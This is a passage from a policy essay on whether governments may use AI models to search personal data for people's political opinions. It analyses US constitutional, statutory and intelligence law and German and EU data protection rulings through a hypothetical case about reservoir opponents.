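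The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026) states that 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, contained Section 702 information in 2025. It credits the programme with helping to stop an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe. It also describes how the FBI searched for information about Americans and learned the extent of a foreign government's campaign against an activist in the United States, including a plot to kidnap and kill the activist. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, adds that the staff of the government's privacy oversight board learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that such searches had helped to stop.

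These are serious benefits, and the foiled plots are better evidence of them than the percentage is. An article counts towards the percentage even if only one sentence in it relies on Section 702 information. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the agencies could have learned the same thing another way.

More importantly, the evidence is about a different kind of search. The agencies describe searching for Americans by name, and they chose the foreign targets beforehand. None of the published successes began with a search for people who held a certain opinion. In the activist's case, the search may well have protected someone whose views a government wanted to punish.

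A defender of searching by opinion could reply that extreme views are a useful clue to violence. Even when this is true, it can be a poor reason to compile a list. Suppose that 5,000 people in a province of one million fiercely oppose the reservoir, and that five people in the province are planning to sabotage it, four of whom are fierce opponents. An opponent is then about 800 times as likely to be a saboteur as anyone else in the province, so an investigator would want the list. But even if the AI identified every opponent without a mistake, 4,996 of the 5,000 people on the list would be planning no sabotage, and the fifth saboteur would not be on it. A search for people who had bought explosives or copied the plans of the dam would cover far fewer people and might catch all five.

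The same problem arises with foreign agents. An agent posing as an opponent of the reservoir would write much the same things as Marta Lind. Investigators could tell them apart by payments from abroad or contact with a handler, but not by their opinions. In Operation CHAOS, the CIA looked for foreign influence among protesters and found no significant connection.

### Does it matter if only a machine reads the messages?

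Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended mass collection on different grounds in a *Washington Post* article of December 2005. He argued that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy because it is not sentient. Computers first sift the data for names, addresses, phone numbers and other details that may have intelligence value, he wrote, so no officer reads most of the private messages. In the reservoir case, a model might read a million people's records and show an official 140 names. If officials had to read the records themselves, they would also see everyone else's love letters and medical worries.

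This is a good argument against having people do the first reading, since a model does not gossip to neighbours about what it reads. But the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in 2014 that a computer watching you, unlike a dog, can remember the details and pass them on. The law professor Daniel Solove argued in 2007 that people are harmed when an institution uses their data to make decisions about them that they cannot see or challenge, as well as when somebody sees their secrets. Marta would lose her promotion whether a clerk or a model had read her posts.

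Language models also weaken the argument, even if one accepts its premises. The computers Posner described searched for details such as phone numbers, and an officer had to open a message to learn what it meant. An LLM can extract the meaning itself and summarise every person's politics, so an official who reads only the summary still learns the most sensitive thing in the file. Penney's results also suggest that people can feel watched even when they have little reason to think that a human is reading. It would have been unreasonable to expect an NSA officer to look at millions of visits to an encyclopedia.

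Posner accepted that officials might use the data to intimidate an administration's enemies, but he thought this danger was more remote than ever because the American government leaked too much to keep such a scheme secret for long. Former agents did expose the Army's programme, but an AI search involves far fewer people who could leak. Even if Posner was right about machines in general, his argument about leaks supports searching for opinions only while someone is likely to expose abuse.

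### Why threats and opinions are hard to separate

The obvious compromise is to let officials search for threats and crimes but not for opinions, and most people would probably accept this in principle. It is difficult to apply, partly because both kinds of search can use the same model and records, and may differ by only a few words in the instructions.

Threats can be hard to tell apart from harmless remarks. If someone on the valley forum writes that it is time to pull the plug on "the governor's bathtub", this could be a joke, a call to vote against the project or a plan to damage the dam. To interpret the remark, a model looking for threats will use the writer's other opinions as part of the evidence. It therefore works out what many harmless people think, even if the official never asks for that. If the system stores its reasoning, somebody can search it later for opponents.

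Lawful and unlawful plans can also look alike in their early stages. People who organise a march hire coaches, agree on a meeting point and may use encrypted messages, and people who intend to start a fight there may do the same. Officials who wait for clearer evidence may be too late to prevent violence, but if they act on the early signs, most of the people they stop will be lawful marchers.

Governments can also widen what they may search for by changing what counts as a crime. In Xu's data on China, 82 percent of detentions were for political crimes such as association, speech and spreading information. Xu notes that most of those arrested for what they did online had used the internet to mobilise people against the regime. Much of that would be ordinary campaigning in a democracy. A rule that permits searches only for crimes gives little protection where criticism or organising is a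 crime. A vague offence such as "supporting" terrorism can have a similar effect elsewhere.

A rough test of a search is whether it would also return someone who did the same thing for the opposite cause. A search for people who bought explosives and photographed the dam's control room would find a violent supporter of the governor as readily as a violent opponent, but a search for people "hostile to the project" would miss the supporter. The test works less well for groups that combine a cause with violence. A search for people in contact with an ISIS recruiter is a reasonable search for conduct, but it will also return his family and any journalist who has interviewed him.

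## What does United States law forbid, and what does it leave open?

United States law has no single rule against searching personal data for people with a given opinion. Most of its limits apply either before the search, to how the government gets records, or after it, to what officials may do to people because of their views. The limits on getting records no longer restrain an agency that already holds them, and a person whose name merely appears on a list has often suffered no injury that a court would recognise.

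Suppose Marta Lind's valley is in the United States and a federal agency wants to flood it. The agency uses the same records the governor's office used: a payroll, phone locations, forum posts and a list of donors.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a "search" when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. They normally need a warrant for such a search. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what officials may search.

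Where this requirement applies, it should stop a search for a lawful opinion. Opposing a reservoir is not a crime, so the agency could not show probable cause to look for everyone who opposes one. But many revealing records fall outside the requirement. In 1976 the Court ruled that bank customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of their transactions, and in 1979 it took the same view of the phone numbers people dial. Under this third-party doctrine, someone who gives information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on. The Fourth Amendment therefore does not stop the agency from obtaining the record of a card payment to the legal fund, although statutes set some conditions.

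In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for phone locations. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that police needed a warrant for seven days of records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life and people can hardly avoid creating them. It left open whether a shorter period would require one.

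The U.S. Supreme Court answered the question eight years later, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them an hour of anonymised location data for 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union, then two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, even though the police saw only two hours of Chatrie's movements.

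A geofence request is a search by trait, because police start with a place and get back the people who were near it. The trait in this case was being near a robbery, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, recognised that even two hours of data would also let officers look into "a gun show, say, or a political rally". Police use of the method grew quickly, with Google receiving its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

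The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found it invalid because it let officers choose which users to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A warrant for an AI search would have the same weakness if officers could write new questions after seeing the first answers.

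Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He objected that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google, which most account holders do not do, and that the Court had announced a sweeping rule in a case about an obsolete technique. Google has stored location history on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant used in the case.

It is uncertain how far the ruling applies beyond location data. Kagan compared location history to emails, photos and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them, but she left the rulings on bank records and dialled numbers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through apps. The lawyer William Fallon points to the earlier *Commonwealth v.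 Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Search records matter here because they can reveal an opinion much more directly than a phone's location can.

### Data the government buys or already has

The police in *Chatrie* ordered Google to hand over the data. According to Just Security, federal agencies argue that *Carpenter* restricts only compelled disclosure like this, and that they may therefore buy the same kind of data from a broker without a warrant.

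This position has some merit. The broker sells willingly, and a hedge fund or a foreign government could buy the same records. In general, the Fourth Amendment does not stop officials from looking at what any member of the public may see. The main argument against the position is that the phone's owner loses the same privacy whether officials buy the records or demand them. Critics can also quote Kagan, who rejected the idea that "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", people share private information that companies can then pass freely to the government. Her description fits the app data in brokers' databases fairly well. But she also wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, and the majority did not discuss purchases.

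Gorsuch's approach could help the critics too. He treats location history as the user's property, left in the company's care. On that view, a broker might have no right to sell it. An agency would probably reply that the user gave up any property right by accepting the app's terms, which few people read. For now, agencies can keep buying the data, and the people in it will rarely find out that they have grounds to sue.

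If the agency is right about purchases, it needs no warrant to assemble the data it would use to find Marta. It already runs the payroll, and anyone can read the forum. The donor list probably falls under the third-party doctrine if the fund or its bank provides it. Her lawyer would have little to argue except about the location data.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government even less once it has lawfully acquired records. Courts have usually asked whether officials acquired the information properly, and have paid less attention to what officials later look for in it. An important exception is the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man convicted of trying to support terrorists. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated searching messages that intelligence agencies had already collected as a separate event, which must itself be reasonable. In December 2024 a trial judge ruled that the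 FBI should have had a warrant to search for his communications, but she let the conviction stand because the agents had acted in good faith.

That case concerned a search for a known person. Its reasoning could apply more strongly to a search by trait, in which software searches everybody's messages. But a judge could also see such a search as less intrusive, on Posner's theory that no human reads most of the messages.

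### The First Amendment

The First Amendment, which protects speech and association, gives Marta her best claim if the agency punishes her. In the leading case on public employees, *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that an Illinois school board had violated the Constitution by firing a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter to a newspaper that criticised how the board raised and spent money.

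People whom the software wrongly flags also have a claim. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a New Jersey police officer collected a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. The Court held that he could sue even though they were wrong, because the employer's motive was what mattered. On that reasoning, a teacher whose brother had borrowed her card could sue, as Marta could.

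Punishment for protected speech is hard to prove. An employee has to show that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalty, and the employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Marta would first have to learn that a list existed. The agency could then point to a weak reference or a better candidate, and if it treated the 140 people on the list slightly differently, each of them might find the explanation plausible.

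Challenging the search before it has led to any punishment is harder still. A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Army's surveillance of protesters. Some of those under surveillance argued that the programme discouraged them and others from speaking. The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, because a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one.

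In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge Section 702 because they could not prove that the government would intercept their own conversations. The money they had spent on avoiding interception did not give them standing either, because the Court considered that spending voluntary.

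These rulings make it hard to sue, because people have only a suspicion of harm before it occurs and may never see the evidence that connects it to the search afterwards. Penney's study of Wikipedia readers measured the kind of deterrence that the *Laird* majority considered too subjective, but a statistical effect on millions of people does not show that a particular plaintiff was injured.

Two recent lawsuits test these limits. In one, *AAUP v. Rubio*, organisations of university teachers and Middle East scholars challenged the government's attempts to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech. At the trial, an official testified about using names from the Canary Mission website. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, and that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens.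 In January 2026 he ordered that if the government changed the immigration status of a member of these organisations, courts would presume retaliation unless officials could show a proper reason.

The scholars won partly because the government's actions were visible. It had arrested well-known people, and senior officials had boasted about the policy. The judgment mainly concerns what happens to people after officials find them, so it gives much less protection against a model that reads members' posts and stores what it infers.

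The second lawsuit challenges the monitoring itself. In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other unions sued over the government's surveillance of visa holders' and permanent residents' social media. They argue that the programme singles out viewpoints the administration dislikes, and that members have responded by deleting posts and withdrawing from union activity. To overcome *Laird*, they argue that this harms the unions themselves, because organising is harder when members go silent. That injury is more concrete than a feeling of unease, but the members' silence is still a response to surveillance that most of them cannot prove they were under.

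### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer than either amendment to forbidding the search. Congress passed it after Watergate and the disclosures about the Army's files. It bars federal agencies from maintaining any record that describes how a person exercises First Amendment rights, and it defines "maintain" to include collecting and using. A spreadsheet of employees who oppose the reservoir is plainly such a record. The agency's copy of Marta's forum posts probably is too, once the agency has linked them to her name.

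The ban has three exceptions. A statute can authorise the record, the person can consent to it, or the record can be "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The agency that wants a store of personal data would have trouble using the third exception, but the FBI could use it more easily by describing a search for opponents as part of an inquiry into possible sabotage. A memorandum such as NSPM-7, which associates broad political opinions with terrorism, makes that description easier to defend.

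Courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about the journalists who ran Antiwar.com because it was no longer relevant to any FBI investigation. But a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record that was relevant when collected. Under that ruling, a brief inquiry could produce a permanent file of opinions.

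Many of the Act's other protections depend on how an agency searches. They cover a "system of records", defined as a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or other personal identifier. This made sense in 1974, when the obvious danger was an official pulling someone's file. An agency that searches a collection only by trait can argue that the collection is not a system of records, and that it therefore need not publish a notice about the collection or let people see and correct their records. Courts have applied the ban on recording First Amendment activity more widely, but without a public notice, people are unlikely to learn that the collection exists and invoke the ban.

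The Act also has weak remedies. A person can win damages only for an intentional or wilful violation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that such damages cover financial loss but not distress. Foreigners without permanent residence have no rights under the Act, so the students whose posts the State Department examines cannot use it. The Act does not bind state governments either. If the governor's office in an American state had searched for Marta, she would have had to rely on the Constitution and that state's own laws.

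Much of the recent litigation under the Privacy Act concerns access to databases and their merging. After the Trump administration told agencies in 2025 to share records, unions and advocacy groups sued to keep its cost-cutting team, DOGE, out of Social Security files. A judge in Maryland restricted the team's access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the restriction while the case continued. In November 2025 a judge in Washington stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE, after another judge had refused to do so in May. The November order relied mainly on tax confidentiality law, which is stricter than the Privacy Act. These lawsuits can slow the merging of records, but they concern which officials may see the data and for what official purpose, and leave open whether someone with lawful access may ask a model about people's political opinions.

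### Foreign intelligence

Section 702 allowed intelligence agencies to collect messages from US companies without a separate court order for each foreign target. The agencies also obtained the messages of Americans who wrote to those targets. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after a dispute. In *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the dispute concerned both privacy and the future of the nation's top intelligence office.

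In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension, after Republican rebels had defeated two other versions, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). The bill's text in the Congressional Record would have added a civil liberties review of the FBI's searches. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the bill also included criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement, and that the Senate passed a 45-day extension instead. DeCamp (2026) reported in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* that when those 45 days ran out, a further extension needed two thirds of the House and failed by 198 votes to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against.

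Collection nevertheless continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours reform, that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

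After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The statute bars a court from reaching this conclusion about an American solely because of activities the First Amendment protects. These rules would leave little room for new collection based on opinion. But agencies would not automatically have to delete the messages they already hold, which they can normally keep for five years and sometimes longer.

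The restrictions on searching those messages focus on search terms that identify an American. If an analyst types Marta's email address, the rules apply. But if the analyst asks a model who is organising against the reservoir, the model can return her name without anybody having entered it, as Just Security points out. Section 702 would reach Marta only if she had been in touch with a foreign target, perhaps a dam engineer abroad whom the agencies were watching for other reasons. It is therefore better suited to finding Americans with foreign contacts and a certain opinion than to finding every opponent.

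Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is broader. It governs intelligence collection that no statute covers, and it lets agencies collect data abroad in bulk, without a specific target. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each for 30 days. The CIA has collected financial records in bulk, including those of Americans. Courts do not supervise any of this. When the FBI searches the data for Americans, it has no specific query rules, only a general requirement of a "valid purpose".

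The Defense Department's procedures forbid collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. This rule would apply to a search made only to find people with certain political views, but the word "solely" leaves a gap, because an analyst can usually name a second purpose. Just Security argues that the administration has made a second purpose easier to find by classifying foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorists. An American organisation with some link to one of these groups could then become a subject of foreign intelligence.

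The lapse of Section 702 could put more surveillance under executive control. The Congressional Research Service reports that shortly before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order might have fewer safeguards than Section 702 did.

### Rules the executive branch writes for itself

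In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a common framework for commercially available information. It calls for stronger protection of "sensitive" data and lists possible safeguards, such as restricting access, requiring a written reason for a search, and deleting information about Americans.

Under the framework, each agency decides for itself which data is sensitive and which safeguards to use. A dataset is sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a minimal volume showing their "pattern of life" over an extended period. Just Security notes that the framework does not name location data as sensitive, although the Supreme Court considers it revealing enough that police need a warrant to demand it. The framework also does not address how LLMs might weaken the safeguards. An agency that took the framework seriously could use it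 to block a search for opponents of a reservoir, but a less scrupulous agency could probably approve the search without violating it.

A second set of rules came in October 2024, when President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that listed forbidden uses. One was using AI to profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, including free expression and association. This was about as direct a ban on searching for disfavoured views as the federal government has ever written. However, the word "solely" appeared here too, agencies had wide discretion, and almost all the oversight was internal. Still, an analyst ordered to list "unAmerican" teachers could have cited the ban in refusing.

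President Trump rescinded both documents on June 5, 2026 and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The new memorandum requires the use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, but it left the details to a governance framework due in September 2026. A general duty to obey the law adds little when the law has the gaps described above. The administration has given much the same assurance in its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, saying that existing law already bars mass surveillance of Americans.

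The change also shows how fragile such rules are. Biden's ban lasted less than 20 months, and Trump needed no vote to remove it.

### The bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act responds most directly to data purchases among the pending proposals. It would prohibit federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that American agencies would lose access to information that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy.

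That objection is accurate, but it is a better argument for restricting brokers than for allowing another buyer. A foreign government that buys Marta's location history usually cannot dismiss her or open a tax investigation into her. The bill's real limitation is that it covers only how agencies acquire data. It would have made it harder for the agency to get a year of phone locations, but it would not have protected public forum posts or stopped the agency from searching its own files.

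The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which also has sponsors from both parties, would restrict purchases and reform foreign intelligence surveillance more generally. Just Security supports the bill but argues that Congress must also address LLMs directly. It calls for agencies to disclose how their models perform and affect Americans, and to show that the limits on keeping and searching data still work when a model does the searching.

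The most contested proposal would require a warrant before officials search Section 702 data for Americans' messages. On November 12, 2026, more than 25 civil society groups called for a warrant or other court order, and opposed renewing the law by adding it to the annual defence bill at the last stage of negotiations. Some conservatives also want a warrant requirement. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said after the June vote that his party's rebels would support renewal only if it included one. They think the government should not be able to read an American's emails without a warrant merely because it was targeting the foreigner at the other end.

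Opponents reply that the agencies collected the messages lawfully and need to search them quickly. At the start of an investigation, an officer may have a name and a concern but not probable cause, and the American whose name is searched may be the intended victim, as in the plot to kidnap an activist. Staff of the PCLOB, the government's privacy oversight board, concluded that searches about Americans still have significant national security value. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the staff also worried that recent reforms had made FBI agents reluctant to run even proper searches. The Senate Republican Leader (2026) called for renewal "without harmful new restrictions".

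Both sides also cite the FBI's record. Its reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that internal rules can work. But the Brennan Center says the 2025 figure is incomplete because agencies used filtering tools that bypassed the rules.

The strongest argument against a warrant rule concerns emergencies, but a bill could answer much of it with exceptions for imminent danger and for victims who consent. The argument is much weaker as a defence of searching for opinions. No emergency requires an official to find everyone who dislikes a reservoir. Officials would find it hard to show probable cause for such a search, and that is a good reason to require them to do so.

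A warrant rule might still miss searches for people with disfavoured views. The Congressional Research Service describes the proposal as a warrant for queries that use "U.S. person terms", and a Senate bill, S. 3893, contains such a requirement. An analyst would need a judge's approval to enter Marta's name, but might not need it to ask a model to find opponents of the reservoir, because that query names nobody. A bill could close this gap by requiring a warrant whenever a search returns an American's messages, whatever the analyst typed. That would be harder to administer, since the software may have to process the messages before it can identify who is American. The warrant proposal would also leave foreigners abroad unprotected, even when an American official is searching for their opinions.

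The fight over timing reflects the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Supporters of Section 702 wanted to attach its renewal to the defence bill before the new members arrived. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that these supporters included two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, whom privacy advocates accused of ignoring the voters. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open on December 4.

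If the defence bill leaves Section 702 out, reformers will have a stronger position from January 2027. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has predicted "a very different 702" in the first quarter of the year, according to Baratta, and gave that as a reason to hurry. The March expiry date would put pressure on both sides, because the government would want to keep the programme running and reformers could refuse to renew it without a warrant rule. But the government might ask the surveillance court for a new certification before then, and President Trump could veto a bill he considered too restrictive. If the defence bill renews Section 702 without a warrant rule, most of that pressure would disappear, and reformers would have to wait for the next expiry date or pass a separate law.

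## What do European and British law forbid?

European law generally requires a separate justification for each new use of personal data, even when the state collected the data lawfully. Under American law, by contrast, an agency that already holds Marta Lind's records needs little further permission to search them for her opinions. A German case about police software gives the fullest account of how the European rule applies to automated searches.

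### The German judgment on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham platform and ran an adapted version called hessenDATA. The platform linked separate police databases and added phone records and the contents of seized phones. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to it and police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hesse justified the platform partly by citing the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed how poorly police shared information.

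About 12,000 of those cases a year were precautionary, meaning police wanted to prevent serious crimes before there was any concrete sign of danger. Two groups of complainants challenged the Hessian law that allowed this, along with a nearly identical law in Hamburg. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) decided both challenges on February 16, 2023, in *Automated data analysis*.

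The court started from purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. German police may reuse data for the task that justified collecting it. They may reuse it for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect the same data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Police who tapped a phone to prevent a bombing could not reuse the recordings to look for shoplifters.

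The court then held that this rule may not be enough when software links the data. The rule dates from a time when people did most of the linking and were limited by their working hours, as the Army's analysts at Fort Holabird were. The court accepted that removing this limit is a legitimate aim, but pointed out that software can produce profiles that nobody could have assembled by hand. Linking stored data can therefore be a new intrusion, beyond the original collection. Processing the data also affects the rights of everyone in it, including people the search does not return.

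This answers part of Posner's defence of machine reading, because the court did not accept that there is no intrusion until a human looks. It did agree that the intrusion is milder when software checks someone's data in seconds, finds no match and triggers no further action.

The more revealing the data and the method are, the stronger the justification must be. An analysis is more intrusive if it uses data about people who are not suspected of anything, or data from social networks or intelligence agencies. The court also considered a search more intrusive if it is not aimed at particular people or based on the known facts of a case, and especially if the software evaluates people instead of simply finding matches.

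| How intrusive the analysis is | What must justify it |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because it can profile someone's movements, behaviour or relationships | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
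| Minor, because it reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts. These facts must indicate what kind of incident is likely, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved, at least clearly enough for police to aim the surveillance mainly at those people.

A police search for teachers who oppose the reservoir would fail this test. It would examine many people's data without a suspect and evaluate what they think, even though their opposition endangers nobody. Even with good evidence of a plot against the dam, police would have to concentrate on the suspected plotters. The court also warned that automated analysis becomes harder to justify the more it risks discrimination on grounds the constitution prohibits, including political opinions.

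The judgment restricts AI directly. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly rule out "self-learning systems". The court's main worry was that nobody can check how such software reaches its results. That worry also applies to a language model whose files no longer change, though a government might argue that such a model is not learning. The court also required legal safeguards for complex software that does not learn.

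The court declared Hamburg's provision void, although police had never used it. In the United States, the complainants would probably have lacked standing. Hesse's police could keep using their state's provision until September 30, 2023 at the latest, but only if they suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. Officers also had to justify each analysis in writing.

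The complainants won only in part. Both states kept their separate power to analyse data to avert a danger. The court did not decide whether the laws had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently.

### What German legislatures did next

The judgment set out how legislatures could write a lawful power, and many have tried to do so. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of new state and federal laws and reports that two already face constitutional complaints. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the limits the court described, especially limits on which data to include.

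Hesse rewrote its law and in December 2024 lifted restrictions on the use of AI. One of the complaints concerns this law. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a submission to the court from a German hackers' association, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) argue that the law lets police use almost any technical method. The law bars a direct connection to the internet, but police can import stored internet data of any type and in any amount, so they could load a large collection of social media posts. The law excludes data on the basis of how police obtained it in only two cases, when it comes from bugged homes or from covert searches of whole computers.

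Hesse's law requires reliable methods that largely avoid error and discrimination, and it allows more complex analysis only for weightier reasons. Kurz and colleagues argue that today's language models cannot meet the first requirement. If they are right, the law already forbids police from using a language model to judge people's opinions, but in practice the ban depends on the police admitting that the model is unreliable.

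In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) argues that the merged database itself seriously intrudes on people's rights, even before anyone searches it, because it permanently combines data on suspects with data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. He considers the laws unconstitutional because they set no time limit or threshold for storing the data. His argument goes further than the 2023 judgment but follows the same logic.

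The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and prosecutors. *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reported on a petition against the bills at their first reading in July. At a parliamentary hearing in September, the vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, Martina Link, called the powers up to date and welcomed wording that does not tie police to a particular technology. A police union representative said the bills allowed access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions. But nearly all the experts from outside the police wanted changes, according to *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026). The law professor Markus Löffelmann called automated data analysis probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had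 considered in 25 years.

In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises the part of the package on criminal investigations for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's approval. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil rights group, objects that police could also give personal data to private companies to train AI. The powers were still at the planning stage on October 20, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

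The German parliament moved faster on intelligence legislation. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reported on November 13 that parliament had passed a reform allowing the domestic intelligence service to use AI to analyse data. To justify the reform, the government cites Russian sabotage and espionage, and says Germany has stopped several terrorist attacks only because foreign agencies supplied the decisive tip.

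This reform matters more for people with disfavoured views than the police bills do, because the domestic service's job includes watching political movements it considers hostile to the constitution, even if they break no law. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the foreign intelligence service, said hostile powers disguise "propaganda as opinion". An agency looking for such propaganda has to examine opinions, most of them genuine. The 2023 judgment offers less protection here because it concerned the police. The think tank interface noted before the reform that the judgment does not transfer directly to intelligence services.

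### Political opinions in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. "Processing" covers collecting, storing, searching and almost anything else a computer can do with data.

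The ban also covers data used to infer sensitive facts. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required some officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that a partner's name receives the special protection if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, Marta's donation and her evening at the village hall become sensitive data once the governor's office uses them to infer her political views.

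From 2017, Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity with political parties from social and demographic data, so that advertisers could target them. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party he did not support. Austrian courts ordered the postal service to stop processing such data about him. He also claimed €1,000 in damages. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that he had to show actual harm, though the harm did not have to be serious.

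The governor's office could try to rely on two of the exceptions. One covers data that a person has "manifestly" made public. Marta published her forum posts under a pseudonym, and the office wants to attach them to her name, which she kept private. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exception narrowly, requiring a clear choice to make the data public. A teacher who had criticised the reservoir in a newspaper under her own name would have a weaker case than Marta, but the office would still need a lawful reason to put her on a list.

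The other exception allows processing for a "substantial public interest" under a law that is proportionate and contains safeguards. A province could hardly argue that listing its critics met this standard, but it might pass a vague law on "the integrity of public service" and rely on that.

The GDPR also applies to data brokers, who need a legal basis to sell Marta's location history. Legally, this closes much of the American purchasing gap, but the trade continues. In 2024 a broker gave journalists from netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany as a free sample.

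A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police and prosecutors process data to deal with crime. It lets them process data on political opinions only where this is "strictly necessary" and, in most cases, where a law authorises it. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data. These rules would forbid a general list of the governor's opponents, but an investigator looking into a violent political group could probably justify recording its members' views.

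In 2025 the European Commission considered weakening the GDPR. A leaked draft would have given special protection only to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, which would have excluded most of what an AI infers. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published that November.

### What the AI Act bans

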